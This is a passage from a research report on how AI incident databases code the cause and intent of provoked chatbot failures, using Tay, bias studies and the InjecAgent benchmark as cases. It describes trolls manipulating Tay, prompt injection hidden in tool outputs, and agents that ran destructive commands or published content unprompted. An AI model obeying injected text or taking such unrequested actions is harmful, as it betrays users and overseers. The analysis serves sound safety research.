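Several other groups have checked their coding, although they asked different questions. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that finds incidents relevant to a narrow question, such as how often chatbots encourage self-harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 failures of a working AI service by their technical cause.

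| Study | What coders decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | Whether an incident fits the question, for self-driving cars | Kappa 0.56 between people, 0.69 between the model and people |
| Mengesha and colleagues | The same, for chatbots | Kappa 0.68 between people, 0.81 between the model and people |
| Jiao and colleagues | Type of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | How the system failed | Alpha 0.67 |
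| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical cause of a service failure | Kappa 0.89 |

Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement. By convention, researchers should draw firm conclusions only when alpha is above 0.80, and tentative ones when it is between 0.67 and 0.80. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about how systems failed as provisional.

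The result most relevant to provoked failures comes from two members of the team who coded incidents independently. They agreed least on distinctions such as whether someone had used a system improperly or maliciously. A coder would face the same choice with the man in the furniture shop's channel, who broke the rules but may have meant the woman no harm.

The highest agreement score comes from the easiest conditions. Engineers followed a rulebook they had refined on a pilot sample, and chose between faults in the infrastructure, the model's configuration, the software that runs it and day-to-day operations. None of these options requires judging anyone's intent. The check covered only 31 failures, though, and the confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.75 to 1.

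Unlike the MIT pilot, Mengesha and colleagues compared their model with each person separately. The model agreed with people on the overall decision at least as well as they agreed with one another. But on one part of that decision, whether the harm in question had happened, the model's average kappa with people was only 0.51 for self-driving cars, compared with 0.80 between people. Mengesha and colleagues had three or four raters per topic and call the exercise a sanity check. They didn't ask the raters or the model who had caused the harm.

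According to the AI Incident Database, CSET has two annotators classify every incident independently, followed by peer review and random quality checks. This is stronger than using a single coder, but CSET's charts don't include a figure for agreement between annotators. The database also has a separate page for one annotator's labels, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, so outsiders may be able to partly work out how far the annotators agree.

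Kumar and colleagues were right not to publish an agreement figure for AIR. A reviewer who sees "the agent acted" already filled in needs a reason to change it, so a high figure might have measured reluctance to object. Their flags on debatable causal roles are more useful because they show where the coder had doubts.

### How coders can agree and still be wrong

Clearer rules usually raise agreement, but they don't always make the labels more accurate. In a study by Miller and colleagues, hospital coders recorded 28% of gun assaults as accidents. Two coders who both followed the official default and recorded an assault as an accident would agree on the wrong label.

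Jiao and colleagues used a rule that could have a similar effect. When a report described several failures, coders had to choose the one closest to the harm. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn photographs of classmates into fake nudes. The researchers coded this as malicious use and left the app's lack of restrictions out of their counts. Coders who follow this rule will tend to agree on the last person who acted, even when other failures contributed.

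#### Good and bad side effects

Coders may also agree because they share an ordinary human bias. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a plan to raise profits after hearing how it will also affect the environment, which he says he doesn't care about. Half the participants read that the plan would harm the environment, and the other half read that it would help.

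According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but 23% said he had helped it intentionally. A second experiment with 42 people used a story about a lieutenant and his soldiers and produced a similar gap (77% to 30%).

Measuring agreement would not have revealed this bias, because agreement is nearly the same in both groups even though their majority answers are opposite. Two people picked at random from those who read the harmful version would give the same answer about 70% of the time, compared with about 65% for two who read the helpful version. Incident databases contain almost only harmful cases, so their coders may call too many side effects intentional without ever seeing the helpful cases that would make the bias apparent.

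Psychologists disagree about whether this is a mistake. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Uttich and Lombrozo that people are responding to a broken norm, moral or not. Knowingly breaking a norm may be evidence of what someone wants. If the proposal is right, coders might be quicker to call the insult to the woman intentional because the man was already breaking the shop's rules, even if he didn't know she was there.

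Using a language model as the second coder may not correct for human bias in judging intent. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found little sign of Knobe's effect in models that had received only their initial training on text. Further training of the kind used to make assistants strengthened the effect in every model tested. If the MIT tracker's models also show it, their agreement with human reviewers on intent partly reflects a shared bias.

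#### Blame between people and machines

Awad and colleagues (2020) studied blame in cars that a person and a machine drive together. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian and rated how much each driver was to blame. When only one driver had made a mistake, they blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the machine less. In an earlier version, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), average blame for the machine was 75.56 in a fully autonomous car and significantly lower in every car with shared control. Participants rated people and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability don't explain the difference.

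A jailbreak also involves a person and a machine, but there the person wants the failure. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, come closer to this. In one experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated the AI and its user separately, from 0 to 100:

| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
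|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack the accounts | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
| The user asks for money and the AI chooses hacking | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| The AI decides by itself to seek money and to hack | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

In the first version, which most resembles a provoked failure, participants rated the user as the greater cause. Yet they thought the theft about as unlikely without the user as without the AI. In effect, they found both necessary under the but-for test and ranked them on some other basis. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as having little freedom to refuse. The furniture shop's case falls between the first two versions, because the man asked for rudeness but not for an insult to the woman.

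Another experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts. Participants still rated the person as more of a cause than the AI, by 83 to 57. A person can therefore expect more blame than the AI whether they give the harmful order or obey it.

The number of parties in the story also affected the ratings. When Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that acts on its instructions, the user's causal rating in the second version fell from 51 to 25, even though the user had done the same thing and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Adding a careless developer also lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Coders might likewise give a provoker less weight if the form lists more of the other parties.

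All these stories are about one crime, and the participants were British and American volunteers recruited online. Carro and Lagnado also point out that someone who orders an AI to hack a bank might be testing it. They didn't tell participants whether the order was a test, and knowing this could change the answers considerably.

#### Removing the AI from the form

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to blame for the AI when a form has no place for it. In the study, 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases of unintended harm. Each read two cases and divided the fault between the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again among the other three.

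Three participants who had started with identical figures show the range of responses:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | |
| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. The second divided that share among the other parties roughly in proportion to the blame they already had. The third took blame away from the company and gave more to the victim and the user. In 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share moved to the victim or the user. In 27% of verdicts, victims or users received more blame, and the company less, than they would have under a proportional split like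 the second participant's.

The MIT taxonomy lets coders choose "AI" as the main cause, while AIID's party fields are mainly for people and organisations. A coder using both might therefore judge the person who provoked the failure more harshly in AIID, even from the same evidence.

The experiment also suggests that coders may be more reliable if they answer factual questions about each party, such as whether it contributed to the harm and could have prevented it, than if they divide responsibility into percentages. Participants' answers to such questions predicted which of two parties they would blame more in 84% of comparisons, against 58% by chance. When two parties had identical answers, however, participants gave them similar shares of blame only 37% of the time, against 27% by chance.

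#### Judging a decision by its outcome

People also judge a decision more harshly if it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 people 15 descriptions of medical decisions that differed only in who made the decision and whether it succeeded. According to *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, participants rated the successful decisions higher, although they said outcomes shouldn't affect their judgement. *Refinement of Outcome Bias Measurement in the Parental Decision-Making Context* found the same bias among 46 people who judged parents' decisions. The average gap between ratings for good and bad outcomes was 1.7 standard deviations, which is very large.

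Suppose two shops each put all their visitors into one shared conversation with the same chatbot, and a visitor provokes an insult at only one of them. Coders will probably judge that shop's decision more careless, though both shops made the same decision. The other shop had no incident, so it won't be in the database for comparison. A team could measure this bias by describing the decision to some coders without telling them what happened next.

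### How press accounts pass on a framing

Two coders who read the same news stories also share any errors in them. For example, coders who relied on Musk's first explanation of Grok's antisemitic posts would probably have agreed that users were the main cause, but three days later xAI blamed its own instructions.

Provoked chatbot failures are especially likely to come with an explanation from the company. Mengesha and colleagues' examples of incidents that public databases tend to capture include a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. The statement may be brief. According to a note on the AI Incident Database's website, a detailed written account of what went wrong could be used against the company in court, so the people who understand a failure best have reason not to write one.

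Critics' framing can also bias coders. Shambaugh titled his article about the matplotlib affair *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which presents the agent as the culprit. A coder who relied on that title would choose "AI", although Shambaugh thought there was a 20% chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack.

Collecting more articles doesn't necessarily help, because ten articles that repeat one company statement are one source. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the OECD's monitor groups articles within a moving window of four days, so a later story that corrects the first explanation may become a separate event, leaving the original record uncorrected.

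Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, found that commentary in news reports contributed to errors in his automatic classifier. He therefore had the model rate severity in a separate step, using a structured list of harms without the commentary. Spot checks still suggested that about 20% of severity ratings differed from a person's by one or two points. The model had already chosen the cause and intent in the first step, from the full reports, so this safeguard didn't cover the fields where a company or a critic has most reason to influence the account.

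The MIT pilot couldn't detect this problem, because the reviewers also had to rely on the reports. A better test would give one group of coders the press coverage and another the full chat log and the company's internal records, then compare their labels.

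## How the coding changes the lessons drawn

People use incident records to decide what to repair, so two defensible codes for the same event can lead to different repairs. The record of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, shows that these repairs can differ greatly.

### Tay's record

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenage girl and learned from the people it talked to. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account a few hours later and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Users exploited a function that made Tay repeat whatever they told it to. Tay also picked up some of their language and used it unprompted. When another user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais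 was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay* (2016). Its head of research, Peter Lee, said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one, and he took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He didn't explain what weakness the attack had exploited.

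Critics called the Tay incident a design failure. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had often targeted, argued that a bot learning to talk on Twitter would naturally learn some abuse, and that Microsoft should have planned for this. According to a Wikipedia article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Madhumita Murgia of *The Telegraph* suggested that Microsoft would present the incident as a well-meant experiment and shift the debate to Twitter users' hatefulness.

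The two accounts fit different tweets. A troll had to ask for each repeated slur, but nobody asked for the reply about Gervais. Removing the repeat function would have stopped only the repeated slurs. Press reports don't say how many tweets of each kind there were, so it is unclear which fix would have prevented more harm.

The AI Incident Database has applied four classifications to Tay. One is Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which covers technical causes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* and the Japanese version of the same record, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 6*, show these values:

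| Classification | Cause or main entity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy | Specification, robustness and assurance | No value shown |
| CSET's second taxonomy | No value shown | No value shown |
| GMF | No value shown | No value shown |
| MIT, English version | AI | Unintentional |
| MIT, Japanese version | Human | Intentional |

Software gave the two versions opposite MIT codes for the same event and the same 28 news reports. The English version has an older title, so the software probably ran again between the two. Both sets of codes fit the MIT definitions, since Tay generated the harmful content and the trolls wanted it to. But anyone counting causes would classify Tay differently depending on which version they used.

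CSET's annotators could choose several causes, and they chose all three available. "Specification" means that the system's behaviour didn't match its designers' true intentions. "Robustness" means that its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe, and "assurance" means that people couldn't adequately monitor or control it while it was running. Together these cover much of what Microsoft and its critics said. But all three describe weaknesses in the system, so none of them shows that anyone was trying to exploit them.

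The party fields don't name the trolls either. The fields list Microsoft and "Taybot" as developers and deployers, and Twitter users as the harmed party. Since the trolls were also Twitter users, the only party field that could include them is the one for victims.

CSET's annotators also rated Tay's autonomy as "medium", which means that a person oversees each action. Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute, so nobody could have checked them all. Kumar and colleagues rate the remote-jobs bot that Twitter users hijacked in 2022 as fully autonomous, because it chose and published its posts without human approval. That description seems to fit Tay better, and it suggests a fix that "medium" obscures, which is to check posts before they go out.

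### From code to remedy

The next table adds illustrative codes for Tay under CSET's six mechanisms and AIR's causal roles. These added codes don't come from either scheme's own data.

| Code | Where it comes from | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI, unintentional | MIT, English version | Retrain the bot and test it for longer |
| Human, intentional | MIT, Japanese version | Suspend the trolls' accounts |
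| Specification, robustness and assurance | CSET's first taxonomy | Limit what the bot may learn, filter its inputs and watch it more closely |
| AI misuse | Illustrative, CSET mechanism | Remove the repeat function |
| AI failure | Illustrative, CSET mechanism | Stop the bot learning from strangers |
| Integration harm | Illustrative, CSET mechanism | Keep a bot that learns from its users off a public platform |
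| The agent acted, triggered by misuse | Illustrative, AIR role and trigger | Check posts before publication |

"Misuse" fits better than "attack" for the repeated slurs, because the trolls used the function as Microsoft had built it.

Microsoft could have carried out all of these remedies itself except suspending the trolls' accounts, which only Twitter could do. A reader who relied on the code "Human, intentional" would therefore be drawn to account suspension, the remedy Microsoft had least control over.

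Some evidence supports the integration code. Microsoft was already running a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, for about 40 million people in China, and the BBC reported slightly better results there. If the bots were alike, the setting must explain part of the difference. The comparison is loose, though, because Lee described the two cultural environments as radically different.

Microsoft made a further mistake that doesn't fit any code about trolls. On 30 March, it accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing and had to take the bot down again. Suspending 4chan users would not have prevented this, and an investigator would have noticed it only by looking at how Microsoft released its software.

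In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 news articles to see what organisations do after real incidents. They extracted explicit remedies from 6,893 of the articles and labelled them, starting from a list that MIT researchers had compiled from 13 published frameworks. Of the 23,994 labels they assigned, 9,629 (40%) were for kinds of remedy missing from that list. They added four categories: restricting or correcting a system, legal enforcement, financial measures, and avoidance or denial.

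The frameworks mostly describe what a careful organisation would do, which may be why they left out denial. Despite the paper's title, the counts show which remedies the press reported, not which ones worked. The counts are also of articles, so an incident with 28 reports could weigh far more than one with a single report. But researchers could combine these labels with the entity field to check whether incidents coded "Human" more often lead to enforcement and those coded "AI" to repairs.

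### Why the share of intentional incidents is rising

Codes also affect policy when they are added up into totals. The MIT AI Risk Repository classes about half of all incidents in the AI Incident Database as intentional. Its trends page reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share with a human as the main cause. The share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. A reader could easily conclude that AI has become reliable and the main problem is now people.

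The number of failures can rise even as their share of incidents falls. If 60 of 100 incidents came from unreliable systems in one year and 90 of 300 in a later year, the share would halve while the number rose by half. The increases in "Human" and "Intentional" aren't independent evidence either, because a typical deepfake scam is counted under both.

#### More malicious use

One explanation is that people are using AI maliciously more often. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation has clearly risen. Incidents with systems that generate video, voices or images have increased sharply since 2022 and now make up about half of the total. In an older version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, 329 of the 426 incidents with malicious actors (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation.

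Even if this explanation is right, it doesn't mean provoked failures are rising, because the software in a deepfake scam usually works as designed. Of the 988 classified incidents on the AI Incident Database's website, only 76 (8%) are in the privacy and security domain, which includes attacks on AI systems. That number is also a poor count of provoked failures, since Tay is classified under discrimination and toxicity.

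#### More press attention

Another explanation for the rising share of intentional incidents is that journalists now prefer stories about deepfakes and scams. Suppose there are 1,000 AI scams and 1,000 unintentional AI failures every year. If the press covers 10% of each, half of the reported incidents are intentional. If it then starts covering 20% of the scams, the intentional share rises to 67%, even though the number of scams hasn't changed.

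The OECD reports that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This counts against the idea that the press has become preoccupied with AI incidents in general, but it doesn't show whether journalists who cover incidents now choose deepfakes more often. A better test would compare the database with records that don't depend on the press, such as fraud complaints to banks. If both rose at a similar rate, press attention would probably not be the main explanation for the rise.

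*The Guardian* relied on the AI Incident Database's analysis when it reported that deepfake fraud had reached "industrial scale", according to a note on the database's website. The database itself relies heavily on news reports, so the article isn't independent confirmation of the trend.

#### One choice per record

Having to choose a single main cause could also affect which cause appears to be rising, though it can't create a steady rise on its own if the same software applies the same rule to every year. Suppose misuse and a weak safeguard together caused 10% of incidents in 2021 and 30% in 2025, and nothing else changed. The human share rises by 20 percentage points if the software codes all of these incidents as "Human", and the AI share rises by the same amount if it codes them all as "AI". If the software could record both causes, the share of incidents involving each would rise.

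In June 2025, the AI Incident Tracker (2025) added a diagram of several potential causes for each incident, along with notes on ambiguities and alternative interpretations. Researchers may already be able to use these to make a fuller count of incidents in which misuse and a weak system both played a part.

The growth of fraud with generated media is probably real, because the types of system and the types of harm have changed together, though press attention may have exaggerated it. Neither real growth nor press attention explains much about where jailbreaks fall in these totals. That depends mostly on which single cause the software assigns them.

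### Tests that contain only attackers

Incident records can also show what safety tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a set of tests for AI agents that use tools. InjecAgent combines 17 tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 test cases, all of them indirect prompt injections hidden in what a tool returns.

AIR sorts agents and their parts into 12 attack surfaces. Kumar and colleagues matched InjecAgent's tools to the products they most resemble, and the cases covered three of the 12:

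| Attack surface | Test cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise assistants | 434 | 41% |
| Browser agents | 434 | 41% |
| Coding agents | 186 | 18% |
| The other nine, including memory stores and consumer chatbots | 0 | 0% |

AIR also contains 92 failures with no adversary, such as agents that ran destructive commands or published something without being told to. An agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still do these things.

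The figure of 92 makes the comparison look fairer than it is. Kumar and colleagues' breakdown implies that 44 of those failures involved physical machines that don't use generative AI, which InjecAgent was never meant to test. Without them, 48 failures remain, 44 of which did harm. The gap is therefore about half as large as it first appears, though still substantial.

A good score on InjecAgent isn't evidence that an agent is safe in general, though the test's narrow purpose doesn't make it a bad test. Other test sets don't necessarily cover what it leaves out. AgentHarm, for example, tests whether an agent refuses harmful requests, so it also begins with a person who wants something harmful.

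Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that occur without an attacker by varying an agent's workload, permissions and starting state, and checking how it recovers from problems. A furniture shop could give its agent two customers with the same name, or cut the connection halfway through a refund to see whether the agent issues it twice. The number of AIR records of each kind reflects what people chose to publish, so it shouldn't be used to set how many such tests to write.

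### Blaming the attacker or the model

One possible error is to blame attackers for ordinary unreliability. In the earlier example, the shop's chatbot insulted customers in 0.2% of ordinary conversations and 40% of provoked ones. Suppose it has 10,000 ordinary conversations a month and 10 provoked ones. It will produce about 20 insults without provocation and 4 with it. Provokers like to share screenshots, so the public may hear about only those 4. If the shop responds by blocking every provoker, about 20 of the 24 monthly insults will continue.

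The right priority depends on how often people provoke the chatbot. With 1,000 provoked conversations a month, there would be 400 insults from provoked conversations and still only 20 from ordinary ones, so the shop should deal with provocation first. Incident databases usually don't record how many conversations of each kind took place, so a shop can't tell from their totals which problem to deal with first.

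The opposite error is to blame the model for a determined attack. Suppose a thief sends the shop's email agent 4,000 different messages over three weeks before one gets him the customers' addresses. A coder who records "AI, lack of robustness" gives this agent the same code as one that hands out addresses to anybody who asks. The shop might conclude from that code that it should retrain the agent, but it would do better to limit which addresses the agent can see and set an alarm for repeated failed attempts.

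Repairs to the model can also burden people who did nothing wrong. Microsoft designed Tay's successor, Zo, to close down conversations about politics and religion, and Zo would leave if a user kept pressing. IEEE Spectrum reports that this was to keep it from offending anyone. The restriction affected users with honest questions about religion as well as trolls.

### What a fuller record would hold

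A fuller record would describe the trigger, the weakness, the safeguards and the deployer's choices separately. It would also give each party's intent and the strength of the evidence. For Tay, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry for Tay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A 4chan user urged others to flood the bot with abuse, and they made it repeat slurs | Known from press reports |
| Weakness | It repeated text on request and learned from strangers | Likely, but Microsoft didn't name the flaw |
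| Safeguards | Microsoft had prepared for other kinds of abuse | Company statement only |
| Deployer's choices | Microsoft let a bot that was still learning post freely on Twitter | Known |
| Intent of the 4chan users | To make the bot post hate speech | Likely for the organisers, unknown for others who joined in |
| Intent of Microsoft | To experiment with conversation | Known from its public statements |
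| Intent of Tay | Undetermined | None |

This record can include both Microsoft's account and its critics'. It also supports several repairs at once, because it doesn't require a single main cause.

#### Fields that already exist

Most of these fields exist in some scheme, but no single scheme has them all. AIR assigns each trigger to one of eight broad families, although 113 of its 487 records are in the "other" family. It also has fields for safeguards and whether someone bypassed them, but for 390 records (80%), the sources don't mention how the safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues rightly treat this missing information as "unknown", not as evidence that there were no safeguards.

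GMF is the most useful model for recording the weakness. Pittaras and McGregor's *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* describes how annotators attach each technical cause to a passage in a news report, explain their reasoning and mark the cause as "known" or "potential". In one example, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The annotators listed both biased and limited training data as causes. About half of their labels for the first 12% of the database were only "potential".

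However, GMF covers only technical causes, so it has no category for a provoker. Sidhu and colleagues propose a broader reporting template. Reporters first describe what the system observably did, without explaining the cause. They can then select several contributing factors, including the model, the deployment context, user behaviour and the organisation. They also report on safeguards, the system's autonomy and the tools it could use, which would cover many of the deployer's choices.

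The template's main weakness for provoked failures is that "user behaviour" covers the actions of both a fraudster and a confused customer. The OECD's reporting framework, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, separates intentional misuse from human error, and direct causes from contributing factors. The European Commission's draft form instead uses the question "What went wrong with the system?", which encourages respondents to write about the system even if someone spent weeks tricking it.

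For intent, the best model is VERIS, with its separate motive for each actor, provided that coders can also enter "undetermined".

#### The cost of filling them in

Long coding forms often go unfilled. CSET's first taxonomy had 28 fields, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, and annotators completed it for only about 100 incidents. The database's current list of applied taxonomies does not include it. GMF's first annotators were researchers and engineers with doctoral-level expertise, so applying GMF to every record would be expensive.

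Editors could fill in the six fields much faster if they entered only what their sources contain. At an extra 20 minutes per incident, the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026 would have required about 49 more hours of work. Adding the fields to more than 1,800 older records would take over 600 hours, so editors might start with new incidents and the best-known provoked failures. Language models could draft the entries, but the small MIT pilot doesn't show that they can code intent reliably.

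For companies, the greater risk may be legal. A presentation about the AI Incident Database on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, notes that product liability makes it politically difficult to collect data on accidents and malfunctions, whereas companies already collaborate on security incidents. Companies therefore have a reason to describe a failure as an attack, because they can share information about attacks with others in the industry at less risk to themselves. The database's founder thinks progress depends on companies' lawyers and engineers working together more closely.

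Sidhu and colleagues suggest spreading the work over several reports. The first would ask only for what a reporter can reasonably know, and later ones would add technical detail and a fuller analysis of causes. For a provoked failure, the first report could cover the trigger and what each person seemed to want, which press accounts often contain. The company could add the weakness and the state of its safeguards later, using the logs and system documents that Ezell and colleagues want it to keep. Until then, the record would show those fields as "unknown", and readers would know that "attack" was only part of the explanation.
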